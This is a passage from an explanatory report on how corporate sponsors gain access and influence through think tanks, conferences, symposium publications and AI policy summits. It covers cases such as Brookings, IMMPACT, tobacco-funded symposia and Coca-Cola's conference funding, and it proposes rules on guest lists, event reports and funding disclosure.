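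General Electric, for example, wanted to fund work on railways and clean energy, both important to its business. Brookings then held events on those industries where the company's executives appeared with White House and congressional officials. The Japanese conglomerate Hitachi gave $1.8 million over a decade, and Brookings organised public events with senior Obama administration officials and let Hitachi's executives promote their products there. The investment firm K.K.R. gave $450,000, some of it as Brookings agreed to arrange meetings between a K.K.R. executive and community leaders in Philadelphia and Detroit, where the firm was considering property deals.

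Brookings also gave an unpaid senior fellowship to an executive of Lennar, a housebuilder that had donated $400,000, and promoted the large San Francisco development he was running. Martin Indyk, its executive vice-president, conceded that this created the "appearance of a conflict of interest". Brookings did not renew the fellowship.

*Prestigious Think Tank Says It's Not Pandering to Corporate Donors* (Geier, 2016) quotes a reply in which Brookings accused the reporters of using "cherry-picked phrases" from documents that were often informal or drafts. Brookings also said they had ignored evidence that the projects met its standards of scholarly independence. Indyk pointed out that its scholars had also praised developments whose backers gave nothing, and the reporters acknowledged that most Brookings events had no obvious link to corporate donors. Kimberly Churches, the managing director,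 called the wording of contracts with donors such as Lennar and Hitachi "inelegant" but not improper. Indyk said Brookings had since changed its policies to prevent such wording.

Fundraisers exaggerate, so a memo promising influence to a donor is weak evidence that the donor got any. It is much better evidence of what the fundraisers believed donors wanted, which clearly included access to officials. Changing the wording of contracts would not change the practice if the same executives kept meeting the same officials. None of the published documents shows that an official changed a decision because of a Brookings event.

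The same investigation found a closer connection between meetings and policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. General Atomics, which makes Predator drones, gave CSIS tens of thousands of dollars towards a study when the company wanted permission to sell drones abroad. CSIS held confidential meetings at its headquarters and invited the company's lobbyist and officials from the armed forces, the State Department and the office of the defense secretary. One agenda included the item "Political obstacles to export".

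The CSIS report, published in February 2014, supported exports. Its lead author then arranged meetings with defence officials and congressional staff to press for its recommendations. A year later the State Department eased its export rules. CSIS said it does not lobby. A State Department spokesman said officials had heard from think tanks and industry, but the decision was "a considered U.S. government policy". Many others had urged the same change. Officials could reasonably have decided that exports made sense, but at those meetings they seem to have heard mostly from people who wanted to sell.

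### What regulators learn in private

The best argument for closed meetings is that regulators hear things nobody would tell them in public. A company will not describe a failed trial or a security flaw in front of competitors and journalists. Officials also need to test half-formed ideas in private, because an idle public remark about a possible rule could move a share price or commit an agency to a position it has not thought through. People also find it easier to admit a mistake or change their minds without an audience. A regulator that relied only on public hearings would probably write worse rules.

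A company can influence a public hearing by paying for people to come and speak. In June 2015 the FDA's advisers held an open hearing on Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. Many speakers who supported approval had received money from the drug's maker, for instance for travel, or represented groups in a campaign the company had helped create, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

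IMMPACT closed its meetings, charged companies to attend, and gave the drug industry far more places than its critics. Only the closed meetings follow from the need for candour. Dworkin could have held a closed meeting with no fee and invited doctors who treat addiction. His doubt about open meetings has some force, because thirty people will agree on a text more easily without an audience. But the FDA's own advisory committees vote on their recommendations in public, and a split vote shows the agency disagreement that a consensus statement hides.

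A workable compromise is to publish the factual claims, as the Institute of Medicine did with the tobacco companies' submissions, and keep only the discussion private. A company that must keep something secret, such as an unfixed security flaw, can tell the regulator in an official meeting, where the agency keeps its own record and the company doesn't pay a university to attend.

No study seems to have compared what officials learn in closed and open meetings. An organiser who wants privacy could at least say which information requires it and close only the sessions that cover it.

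### The rules on gifts and travel

Officials are subject to ethics rules that organisers need to know before they send invitations. The American rules are among the most detailed.

| Guest | What the guest may accept | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of federal agencies | Little from companies they regulate, beyond items worth up to $20; free entry to a large event with a range of views, if an ethics official approves in writing; travel if the agency itself accepts and reports the payment | Companies paying for their own places beside the official |
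| Congressional staff | Travel connected with their work, if an ethics committee approves it beforehand and they disclose it; organisations that employ lobbyists can usually pay only for one-day events, with an exception that covers universities | A company's general gift to the university |
| Federal judges | Travel and lodging for educational seminars whose organisers disclose their funders; a judicial ethics opinion calls it improper to attend if a funder has, or is likely to have, a related case | Donors who give through a university foundation |

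The rules for judges depend heavily on organisers being honest about their funders, because judges cannot avoid donors who have cases before them unless they know who the donors are. The official forms for the Global Antitrust Institute's seminars in Hawaii, Austin and Florence name only the George Mason University Foundation.

All these rules cover what the official received. At IMMPACT the officials received a free place at a meeting and no payment, while the benefit went to the companies attending with them. An organiser can therefore comply with the gift rules and still run an event that looks corrupt when its emails become public. Approval by an ethics office is not enough either. In 2013 the FDA cleared Lynn Drake, who chaired one of its advisory committees, to give advice at a drug industry conference. Public Citizen's *FDA Must Fix Process That OK'd Advisory Panel Member Giving Advice*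 (2013) reported that she withdrew.

Travel should have stricter rules than meals because a flight and several nights in a hotel are worth far more. The European Commission tightened its rules in 2023, after it emerged that the head of its transport department had accepted free flights on Qatar Airways while the department was negotiating an aviation agreement with Qatar. The simplest rule for an organiser is to have officials' own agencies pay for their travel and rooms. This also gives the agency a reason to ask whether the event is worth attending.

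This rule is harder for small countries to follow. An agency in a poor country may have no travel budget, and if nobody else pays, only officials from rich countries will attend. An international organisation or the host government could pay instead, or the organiser could use money from sponsors with no stake in the rules under discussion. In each case, the agency should choose which official to send, so that a sponsor can't reward a friendly official with a trip.

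### Who gets a seat

Organizers can charge registration fees, but no one should get an invitation in return for payment. After the IMMPACT story broke, Senator Joe Manchin asked the FDA for details of every conference its staff had attended at which anyone paid over $1,000. Gaffney (2013), in *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?*, pointed out that this would cover nearly every major conference. An ordinary medical device conference in September 2013 charged between $995 and $2,595. The amount matters less than whether everyone pays the same, whether the fee is close to the cost of a place, and whether people who can't afford it can come anyway.

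It is better not to charge anyone to attend a small dialogue. Sponsors' employees should go through the same selection as other guests, and the organiser should be willing to invite a sponsor's competitor without inviting the sponsor. If a sponsor withdraws its money when it learns that none of its employees were invited, it was paying for access to the event.

Inviting a balanced group costs money because many critics have no travel budget. Adding four people from consumer groups, trade unions or small charities to a closed workshop would cost $10,000 if each needed $2,500 for travel, hotel and a modest fee. That is less than half of what one drug company paid for a single IMMPACT meeting. Critics also need the papers early because they have no staff to brief them.

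An organiser who fills these seats should check who pays the guests' organisations. POGO's *Drug Money* looked at patient and consumer groups that the FDA had admitted to talks with the industry. At least 15 of them, more than a third, had people from drug or biotechnology companies on their governing boards. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* examined FDA advisory committees between 2013 and 2022 and found representatives whose organisations took drug company money, sometimes without disclosure at the meeting. Such groups may still speak honestly for patients, but an organiser who invites them to balance the industry may be adding to its representation.

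Publishing the guest list is the easiest safeguard, and it doesn't reveal who said what. In February 2014 Manchin and Senator David Vitter wrote to the University of Rochester to ask which companies had attended IMMPACT's meetings, what they had paid and who else was there (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). Four months earlier, it was unclear whether the FDA itself collected this information. A published list of attendees, their employers and who paid for their travel would already have answered most of the senators' questions.

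Some officials and experts will refuse to come if the organiser names them. Someone from a country whose government punishes contact with foreigners has a good reason, and the organiser can list that person by sector alone. A regulator who doesn't want the public to know about a meeting with companies has a much weaker reason. Some gatherings leave no public trace. The Pain Care Forum, which a lobbyist for the opioid maker Purdue co-founded and ran, had no address or website but hosted senior officials from the White House and FDA at its monthly meetings, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

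### AI dialogues and summits

The public record contains some information about who got into recent events and how, but nobody has published evidence that an AI developer paid for a place at a closed dialogue with regulators.

Singapore's expert meeting in April 2025 is a good model for guest lists because its website named the participants and their employers, so anyone can count how many worked for AI developers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety publish the names of the scientists who sign their statements, which is helpful but leaves out attendees who refused to sign and sponsors' representatives who only listened.

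The first IASEAI conference let anyone apply for an invitation, so people the organisers had never heard of could get one. Entry was free, but a campaigner from Nairobi would still have had to pay the fare to Paris. An invitation-only dialogue with thirty seats could reserve three or four for applicants and pay for their travel.

Stanford HAI's boot camp is the clearest example of the access problem. Even if no company helps fund it, people from Silicon Valley get what Brookings' donors valued, which is time with officials in a setting arranged by a respected institution. Stanford could limit company staff to the sessions where they speak, and invite a consumer lawyer or union official to the meals as well as the panels. LegiStorm could count the participants only because Congress requires its staff to disclose such trips. State legislators and foreign officials may face no such requirement,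 so the public might learn how many attend a similar event only if the organiser publishes the numbers.

Free entry does not guarantee equal access. Nearly a thousand people took part in the plenary process for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, but the companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the independent experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since the companies would have to apply the code, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. An organiser who gives developers their own session could hold another for people affected by their products, with the same experts and the same amount of time.

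Governments leave people out for their own reasons. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, Reuters reported that the American delegation would not include technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the government. Nothing suggests that a sponsor was involved, but it meant that fewer American officials at the summit would be able to question company engineers about the companies' own tests.

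Summit side events are probably where access is easiest to buy. A summit brings ministers and regulators to one city at their governments' expense, so a company that wants to meet them only has to hire a nearby restaurant. The official guest list won't show who attended the dinner, and an ethics office may treat it as an ordinary meal. Companies can also gain access by sponsoring part of the official programme. Britain, for example, offered sponsors of its New Delhi pavilion a high-profile audience but did not make clear whether the package included introductions to officials.

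Companies want their events in the official programme, so a host government can set conditions for listing them. It could require organisers to name their sponsors, charge no fee for meeting officials and publish which organisations attended. Calls for sponsors could state that the price includes no private meetings with ministers or their staff. Companies would still hold private dinners, but each delegation could ask its members to report the host and other guests when they get home.

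## Publishing what the meeting concluded

Far more people read about a policy event than attend it. Proceedings, the collected papers or summaries of the talks, stay in libraries and databases for decades. Officials can quote a consensus statement, a text setting out what the participants agree on, long after people have forgotten who attended. The painkiller meetings, for example, produced papers that regulators and company employees wrote together. Organisers therefore have to protect the published text from sponsors' influence, as well as the agenda, the speakers and the guest list.

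### Symposium papers in the fight over passive smoking

In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer in humans. Bero reports that 69 of the 107 public comments on the draft called its conclusions invalid, and people with tobacco industry ties had sent 49 of those 69. They cited selected work that had not been peer reviewed, especially papers from symposium proceedings. The industry could therefore pay for a meeting, have the talks printed and offer them to a regulator as evidence.

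The agency accepted the papers' valid criticisms and improved its report, but kept its conclusion. Washington and Maryland restricted smoking in workplaces even though opponents there relied on the same kind of source. But the number of comments probably delayed the agency's report, and cigarette makers gained a lot from delay. Notes from an industry meeting in London in 1988 describe a plan to set up teams of scientists in key countries to "keep the controversy alive".

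Six of the 11 symposium volumes on passive smoking appeared as special issues of medical journals, so their papers carried a respected journal's name without having passed its peer review. An official who came across one of these papers had little chance of telling it from an ordinary article.

### Why symposium papers suited the industry

In a 1994 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Bero, Galbraith and Rennie compared symposium articles on passive smoking with journal articles on the subject. The symposium articles agreed with the tobacco industry more often, and more of them were reviews, which summarise other people's studies (41 percent, against 10 percent of the journal articles). Only 22 percent of the symposium articles assessed the health effects of passive smoking, against 49 percent of the journal articles. A reviewer can choose which studies to trust, and an author who writes about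 other indoor pollutants can help the industry without discussing lung cancer.

Barnes and Bero (1997) then asked whether the symposium papers were also worse science. They compared 68 symposium articles reporting original research on health effects with 68 from peer-reviewed journals. Two assessors, who did not know the study's hypotheses or who had written the articles, scored each one on its protection against bias, such as whether it allowed for other causes of disease. The symposium articles, which had not been peer reviewed, scored lower even after Barnes and Bero adjusted for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. Neither the source of funding nor the conclusion was associated with the score.

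The following year Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles to find what predicted the conclusion that passive smoking is harmless. An odds ratio of 1 in the table means the feature made no difference.

| Feature of the review article | Odds ratio for concluding "not harmful" | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Author with tobacco industry ties | 88.4 | 16.4 to 476.5 |
| Not peer reviewed | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.4 |
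| Quality score | 1.5 | Below 0.1 to 67.5 |

The figure of 88 is very imprecise, but even the bottom of its range is a large effect. Symposia contained many more reviews than journals did, which probably explains a good part of the gap in conclusions. Among reviews, the author's ties mattered most. These data contain no evidence that sending a review article to referees would have changed its conclusion, but the range for peer review is too wide to rule out a moderate effect.

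In its defence, the industry argued that journals prefer striking results, so a regulator who reads only journals will overestimate the danger. Bero replies that about a fifth of the peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported no statistically significant effect. But she and a colleague found that such results took about two years longer to appear. A symposium volume could be a good place to publish them sooner, as long as readers know that they have not been peer-reviewed.

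Drug companies have used symposium publications too. A company pays for a meeting on its drug, and a medical journal prints the papers as a supplement, an extra issue outside its normal run. Bero cites studies from 1992 and 1994 that found poor, unbalanced articles favouring particular drugs in such publications. Journals may have tightened their rules since. Research on drug trials suggests that checking the methods would not be enough. Company-sponsored trials tend to favour the company's drug, yet a 2003 review found no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of the methods. The bias can come from the choice of research question, or from a decision not to publish unwelcome results.

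### What energy centres write about natural gas

The best-known study of energy is about natural gas. Gas burns more cleanly than coal, and its producers have presented it as a step towards low-carbon energy, but it consists mostly of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Most of the reports that university energy centres write on such questions are not peer-reviewed.

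Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp analysed more than a million sentences from the reports of 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They published the study in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022 and summarised it in Springer Nature Communities' *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*. They scored how positive each sentence was with VADER, a program that uses hand-written rules about words. Centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel money wrote more positively about gas than about wind or hydro power, and as positively about gas as the American gas industry's associations did. Centres less dependent on that money wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Only 23 percent of the reports that Columbia, MIT and Stanford published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged their funding.

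Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy was one of the centres the study described as fossil-funded. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Jason Bordoff of the centre and his Columbia colleague Geoffrey Heal pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, so it would count "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as favourable to gas. VADER rated 68 percent of the centre's 1,556 sentences about gas as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas itself, it rated 24 percent as positive and 65 percent as neutral. About a third of the "sentences" were page headers, references or jumbled columns, and the second most positive passage was a list of footnotes.

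These faults matter less than they seem to, because a program that overstates how positive reports are should do so for every centre, unless some centres' page layouts cause more errors than others do. Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own centre's sentences in those comments, so they did not show that the gap between centres would disappear. They also have an obvious stake in the answer.

Their objection to the comparison groups is stronger. The Columbia centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, such as Russia's cuts to Europe's gas supply, while many of the less dependent centres concentrate on climate change. A report on pipelines will discuss gas differently from a report on emissions, regardless of who funds it. Almond, Du and Papp also left the results that didn't fit out of their headline. The less dependent centres were more positive about gas than about wind, and they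 were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded centres were, even though most donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

The study therefore shows a pattern but not its cause. Almond and his colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal (2025) accept in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*. But even careful academics can make a text sound more certain when they cite it. In *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024) describe the study as concluding that the funding had measurably biased the reports.

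The centre has since posted a longer rebuttal, *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, in which Bordoff and Heal (2025) add that the centre receives its gifts for general use and decides how to spend them. That protects individual reports from a donor's instructions, but donors may still prefer centres whose usual subjects suit them, much as Coca-Cola sponsored a congress on exercise.

Hardly any of the energy evidence concerns events. Hiltner and colleagues found only 35 publications on fossil fuel companies and universities in four countries. Most of them deal with research money, board seats and contracts, and events come up in passing. In 1998 a strategy memo from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended campus "workshops/debates on climate science", and energy companies sponsored MIT's 2021 energy conference. Nobody appears to have compared what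 sponsored and unsponsored energy events publish. The centres' reports are still a reasonable analogy, since an event report also carries a university's name and often skips peer review. But a centre's staff may depend on the same donors for years, while most speakers at a workshop work for other employers.

### Choosing the authors or leaning on them

A text can favour its sponsor because the sponsor found authors who already agreed with it, or because the sponsor influenced what the authors wrote. At the McGill symposium, for example, the tobacco industry relied mainly on choosing whom to invite.

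Exxon used a similar approach in law. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska, a jury ordered the company to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, the extra sum a court can impose for especially bad behaviour. Exxon appealed, and in 1997 it paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards were inappropriate. According to a 2008 study that Hiltner and colleagues describe, corporate-funded articles argued against punitive damages, while articles funded by universities or governments overwhelmingly defended them. Courts at every level cited the Exxon-funded articles, and Exxon's lawyers cited them without mentioning the funding.

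The clearest case of a sponsor shaping a text involves the Canadian coal company TransAlta. Warren Kindzierski, a public health professor at the University of Alberta, reported that coal plants did not harm the health of nearby residents. Emails released under freedom of information law showed that TransAlta had helped assign, review and publicise the work, and that Kindzierski had asked the company for comments on his drafts. The company then used the findings, which had not been peer reviewed, to lobby against closing coal plants.

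Tobacco companies went further with a study meant to discredit early Japanese evidence on passive smoking. Their law firm managed the project, and a consultant published it in 1995 as sole author, thanking "several companies of the tobacco industry" for financial support but not disclosing who controlled the work. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, had not known that the results had been published. He still had the original data, and when he analysed all of it, he reached a different conclusion.

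Both examples of control come from research, and both became known through internal documents. Selecting friendly authors leaves much less evidence, so the record is not enough to determine whether control or selection is more common. Organisers need to guard against both, because a ban on sponsors' edits does not address authors who agreed with the sponsor from the start.

### Proceedings and consensus reports

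The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and include the former Institute of Medicine, publish two kinds of document that outsiders often confuse. The Academies explain the difference in labels printed on the documents and base the instructions in their review guidelines on it.

| | Proceedings of a workshop | Consensus study report |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What people presented and discussed | Findings and conclusions, usually with recommendations |
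| Whose views | Those of individual, named participants | Those of the committee that wrote it |
| What reviewers check | Whether the text is accurate, balanced and properly attributed, and whether readers might mistake anything in it for a consensus | Whether the evidence and reasoning support the conclusions |

In both cases experts from outside the project review the draft. The authors see the comments without the reviewers' names, and one or two outsiders judge whether the authors have dealt with them properly. Reviewers assess whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the result. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the document. Sponsors may not see the document or hear its findings until the review is over and every author has approved the text. After that nobody can make substantive changes, so sponsors never see a draft they could object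 to.

Sponsors influence the report much earlier. Before choosing a committee, National Academies staff work with the sponsor on a "statement of task", the list of questions the study must answer. An executive committee then has to approve it. Reviewers also check that the report stays within this statement, so if a sponsor secures a narrow question, the report will be narrow too, however independent its authors are. As with an agenda, the remedy is to publish the first draft of the questions and show who asked for changes.

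The label stating a document's status can also get lost once the document circulates. When the Academies published an account of a three-day workshop on how funders influence health research, U.S. Right to Know's *National Academies report examines sponsor influence on health research* described it as "an important report" in which the Academies themselves had examined the problem, although the group's director had spoken on one of the panels. If a group that campaigns against hidden influence can present participants' views as the institution's findings, a busy official can too. An organiser should put the document's status in its title and suggested citation, so that people who copy the reference also copy the label.

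At the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), specialists gave evidence but a separate panel wrote the statement. NIH compared the conferences to a court, and the panel resembled a jury. Its members were eminent in their own fields but had no financial or career interest in the subject. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, a typical conference had about 21 speakers. Three presented a systematic review of the research, and 18 were experts who might hold strong opinions. The panel released its draft late on the third and last day. In the six weeks before the final version, it could correct errors and unclear wording but could not change its findings.

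This timetable left almost no time for anyone to lobby the panel, but outside experts could not check its conclusions before the public saw them. The Academies' review allows that check but takes longer. A short workshop on AI rules would benefit more from the NIH method's separation of roles than from its timetable. A developer's engineers can explain how they test a model, and people with no ties to developers can write the conclusions. Those writers may misunderstand technical points, so each speaker should be able to check the passages that describe what they said.

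### Rules for an event report

An organiser can put most of this into a page of rules agreed before the event. The sponsor sees the text when the public does. A sponsor's employee who spoke at the meeting can correct their own remarks, as any other speaker can, but cannot comment on the rest. If the text might reveal a trade secret or an unfixed security flaw, an editor with no ties to the sponsor decides whether to remove the detail and marks any removal in the text.

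At least two outsiders should read any document that makes recommendations, and one of them should be likely to disagree with it. The organiser also has to check the reviewers' ties, which the Institute of Medicine's rules for its tobacco panel did not cover.

The published document needs to record dissent. Before publishing, the organiser can ask participants whether they endorse all of the text, endorse part of it or reject it, print the totals, and let anyone add a signed paragraph. Participants are then less likely to weaken a sentence until everyone can accept it, which is roughly what Thomas Metzinger said had happened to the European expert group's "red lines". Publishing the earlier drafts would let readers see such changes. However, a statement with six reservations attached looks weaker to a minister than a unanimous one. Some participants will also refuse to put their disagreement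 on record, especially if they work for the company they disagree with.

The Academies attribute every view in a workshop summary to a named person. This is harder for closed dialogues, because many officials and company staff attend private meetings only on condition that nobody quotes them. A summary can instead identify speakers by type, such as "an employee of a frontier developer" or "a regulator". Readers can then at least see whether a reassuring claim about safety tests came from the company that ran them, which phrases such as "participants felt" would hide.

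### Statements from AI dialogues and summits

Singapore's expert meeting of 26 April 2025 produced the best-documented example of such a text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025), which the organisers published on 8 May. According to the document, the organisers "synthesized" it from discussions among over 100 participants from universities, companies and governments, and it remains open to further comments. MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025) adds that an expert committee developed the text with input from a wider group. The committee included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, as well as Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute.

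By the standards above, this process has strengths. Outsiders know who was on the committee and who attended, and anyone who objects can send in comments. But "consensus" is a strong word for a synthesis. In the National Academies' terms, a consensus text is one that a committee takes responsibility for after outside review, while a synthesis of what 100 people discussed is closer to proceedings. The institute's announcement does not explain how the committee dealt with disagreement or whether the participants approved the final wording. The institute could answer both questions by publishing how many participants endorsed the text.

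The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) aims to find research that people broadly agree is valuable, in order to build a trusted ecosystem for using AI. The focus on research made agreement easier, because a developer and its critics can agree that better tests are worth funding while disagreeing about whether a failed test should stop a release. An official who cites the document can fairly say that the experts want more research on testing, but it is not evidence of what they think about regulation. The committee could help by listing the questions it did not discuss.

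The text is already being used elsewhere. OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety* sets the Singapore research areas beside the OECD's own AI principles, which many governments have endorsed. The organisers still accept comments on the text, so two officials may cite different versions. Each version needs a date, a number and a list of changes showing who proposed each one, because a company that said little at the meeting could still send in amendments a year later.

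Readers of the signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety also need to know whether the funders saw the draft. Governments, by contrast, negotiate summit declarations line by line, so the declarations record what states would accept, and a delegation may have traded a clause on safety for one on investment. Hosts could publish declarations separately from scientists' statements so that readers don't mistake a declaration for the findings of the scientists who attended the summit.

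A few sentences at the top of the report are enough for a small AI workshop. They might read: "Two editors with no ties to the sponsor wrote this summary. Thirty-one people attended, 24 read the draft and 19 endorse the recommendations in section 2. Three explain their objections at the end. The sponsor did not see the text before publication."

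## Disclosing and tracing the money

The top of an event report can tell readers who wrote and endorsed it, but they also need to know who paid for the event. Most events disclose their sponsors as a row of logos on a website. To find out what such pages leave out, Gunnarsson and colleagues used records requests to obtain emails between Coca-Cola and researchers, then checked them against the websites of the conferences mentioned. Where a website had changed or vanished, they searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

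### How Coca-Cola's money reached 158 events

The emails mentioned 239 events between 2009 and 2018, and Coca-Cola had helped to pay for 158 of them.

| Where the money went | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To the organiser | 28 | $30,000 for a 2015 congress on physical activity, which let the company select a keynote speaker |
| Through an intermediary | 70 | An industry-backed institute inviting a speaker "subject to us getting Coke to pay" |
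| To the speakers | 60 | A €3,000 fee, plus €300 for expenses, offered for a talk at a Greek diabetes congress |

A list of official sponsors is designed to record only the first kind of payment, which accounts for 18 percent of the events. The study doesn't report how many of the 158 events disclosed Coca-Cola's money. For the 60 events where the company paid speakers, internet searches found no disclosure of that support in the programmes, though some speakers may have mentioned it on a slide. Most of the intermediaries acknowledged a link with Coca-Cola, but they didn't always disclose how large it was.

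These numbers describe the emails, not conferences in general. The requests went to institutions whose researchers were already known to work with industry, so the share of events with Coca-Cola money is probably higher than elsewhere. Only six of the payments to organisers have known amounts, which range from $2,500 to $100,000.

Intermediaries were not always easy to recognize. The main sponsor of the 2012 congress in Sydney was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness. Coca-Cola had set up the institute, and Rhona Applebaum ran it while she was a Coca-Cola vice-president. For a European meeting on sweeteners, Coca-Cola offered to pay a researcher through its public relations agency. For another talk, a sweetener lobby group was to cover the $5,000 fee while Coca-Cola paid for the flights.

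How the company paid also depended on the speaker's employer. When a professor asked about a fee, Applebaum replied that the company could pay someone at a private university, but would give a public university's department an unrestricted grant. Payment for one talk would then look like general support for research. Unrestricted grants are usually a safeguard, but an organiser who sees one on a speaker's disclosure form should still ask when it arrived and whether it followed an invitation.

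Coca-Cola sometimes wanted publicity for a speaker but not for itself. Before a 2012 conference in Turkey, one of its managers told a professor that the company hoped to arrange a meeting with health journalists and promised that its name and sponsorship would not come up.

A list of sponsors can be accurate and still leave out the terms of the sponsorship. Applebaum told a group of scientists that sponsoring the Sydney congress had given Coca-Cola two panels, which it had "no part in designing other than suggesting a topic area". A list also doesn't show what an organiser dropped from the programme. Gunnarsson and colleagues mention a Brazilian conference that cancelled a debate on childhood obesity because it might put sponsors off.

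Emails have gaps as well. The list of events published with Gunnarsson and colleagues' study records the 2014 Rio congress only as one where Coca-Cola paid speakers, although the company also gave nearly $250,000 towards it. Anyone tracing money needs several kinds of record. American private foundations list their grants on public tax returns, and some funders publish grant databases. A company's payment to a conference normally appears in neither, unless it goes through the company's own foundation. Companies can also remove records they once published. Coca-Cola used to list its health funding, with amounts, on its website, but the list now survives only in the Wayback Machine.

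### Australia's register of drug-company events

Mandatory disclosure makes information public without anyone having to file a records request. In 2007 the Australian Competition Tribunal approved the drug industry's code of conduct on condition that companies published details of every event they paid for. They had to report the venue, the kind of professionals who attended, the length of the teaching, the hospitality and the total cost.

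*Mandatory Disclosure of Pharmaceutical Industry-Funded Events for Health Professionals* (Robertson, Moynihan and colleagues, 2009) examined the first six months of reports, which covered 14,649 events, or almost 600 a week. The companies had spent about 31 million Australian dollars, including 17 million on food, drink, travel and rooms. A few events were lavish, such as a trip to a two-day conference in Spain for six eye specialists at nearly $11,000 each, but most were not. Hospitality averaged $12 a head at hospitals and $71 at restaurants, and only 74 events cost more than $500 a head.

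The main finding from the register was therefore how often companies paid for small events. They spent about $1,000 a year on such events for every doctor in Australia, much of it in amounts that a reporting threshold would have hidden. At the time, Vermont and Minnesota exempted payments under US$100. Doctors still in specialist training attended 19 percent of the events and were the only guests at 179 of them.

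An audit of the reports also picked out 951 events for review, and the industry's own committee eventually found that 21 had broken the code. The reports gave the cost of meals, but companies did not have to name the speakers or say whether they had suggested or paid them. Even the figures were hard to use, because the companies published them as PDF files, which Robertson and colleagues had to convert into spreadsheets.

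In 2015 a new edition of the industry's code changed the scheme. Companies began to report payments to individual doctors for speaking, advice and travel, and naming the doctors later became compulsory. That filled the largest gap, but companies no longer had to report food and drink, which made up most of what they provided at small events, and the reports on each event ended. By then the register covered more than 116,000 events over four years, according to a 2017 study in BMJ Open by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. Australians can now look up payments to a doctor more easily than details of a meeting. An AI forum would need records of both payments and events, because a workshop can shape policy even if no speaker takes a fee.

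### The forms that American judges file

In the United States, private organisations that pay for federal judges to attend seminars must disclose their funding, and the judges must report their attendance. U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2025) requires the organisation to publish the seminar's topics, its speakers and the organisation's sources of support beforehand. U.S. Courts sets the threshold at $525 a judge. Judges must check that the host has published this information before accepting the trip, and must report attending within 30 days of the seminar's end. Anyone can read both records online for three years.

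A West Virginia judge's report on a January 2026 seminar, which U.S. Courts published, contains the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Host | George Mason University |
| Title | San Juan Colloquium, part of a series named after Judge Douglas Ginsburg |
| Place and dates | San Juan, Puerto Rico, 24 to 30 January 2026 |
| Topics and speakers at the start | 13 talks by four professors from other universities, among them "Products Liability in the Digital Age" |
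| Topics and speakers on 19 February | The same talks, plus interviews and further sessions, several of them led by George Mason faculty |
| Funder | George Mason University Foundation |
| Amount | The form has no space for one |

This is a good record of the teaching. A lawyer with a product liability case before this judge can see that the judge may have heard a lecture on the subject, and who gave it. The two versions also show which sessions the university added after the first notice. The funding entry is almost useless by comparison, because a university foundation collects gifts from many donors and the form names none of them.

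The university used to name its funders. For seminars in 2014, its Law & Economics Center gave U.S. Courts a list of nearly 250, including Google, AT&T, ExxonMobil and the tobacco company Altria. This was more open, but the same list appeared under one seminar after another, without amounts, so readers couldn't tell how much of any seminar Google had paid for. Two entries were anonymous donors, another was DonorsTrust, a fund through which people can give without being named, and one was the word "Test", which suggests that nobody had checked the list.

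Even so, naming sponsors lets outsiders ask questions. The Center for Public Integrity's *Corporations, pro-business nonprofits foot bill for judicial seminars* reported that a judge who dismissed a claim against ExxonMobil and Chevron in 2011 had, two years earlier, attended a seminar that ExxonMobil helped fund. The ruling may have been correct, and one case can't show influence. But a reporter or an opposing lawyer could not have made the connection from a disclosure form that named only a foundation.

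### Why an unrestricted gift can disappear

Under the judges' rules, a host must list anyone who gives money specifically for a seminar or for educating judges in general. If the money comes from general revenue or from gifts raised for other purposes, the host only has to name itself.

At George Mason's Global Antitrust Institute, judges' forms name the university foundation. A separate page on the institute's website lists donors of general support between 2018 and 2023, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, Qualcomm and Visa, and tells new donors to give through the foundation. Someone who knows about both can connect the companies to the foundation, but still can't learn how much each company gave or in which year.

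In a letter to the chief justice, Senator Whitehouse's office (2022) and two members of the House of Representatives complained that the policy doesn't clearly require hosts to name major donors who give indirectly. It also doesn't require them to publish which judges came or what each trip cost. Whether the institute broke the rule is arguable. Teaching judges is one of its main activities, which suggests that it should list its donors, but it also trains foreign officials and comments on policy, so it could say that it did not raise the money to teach judges.

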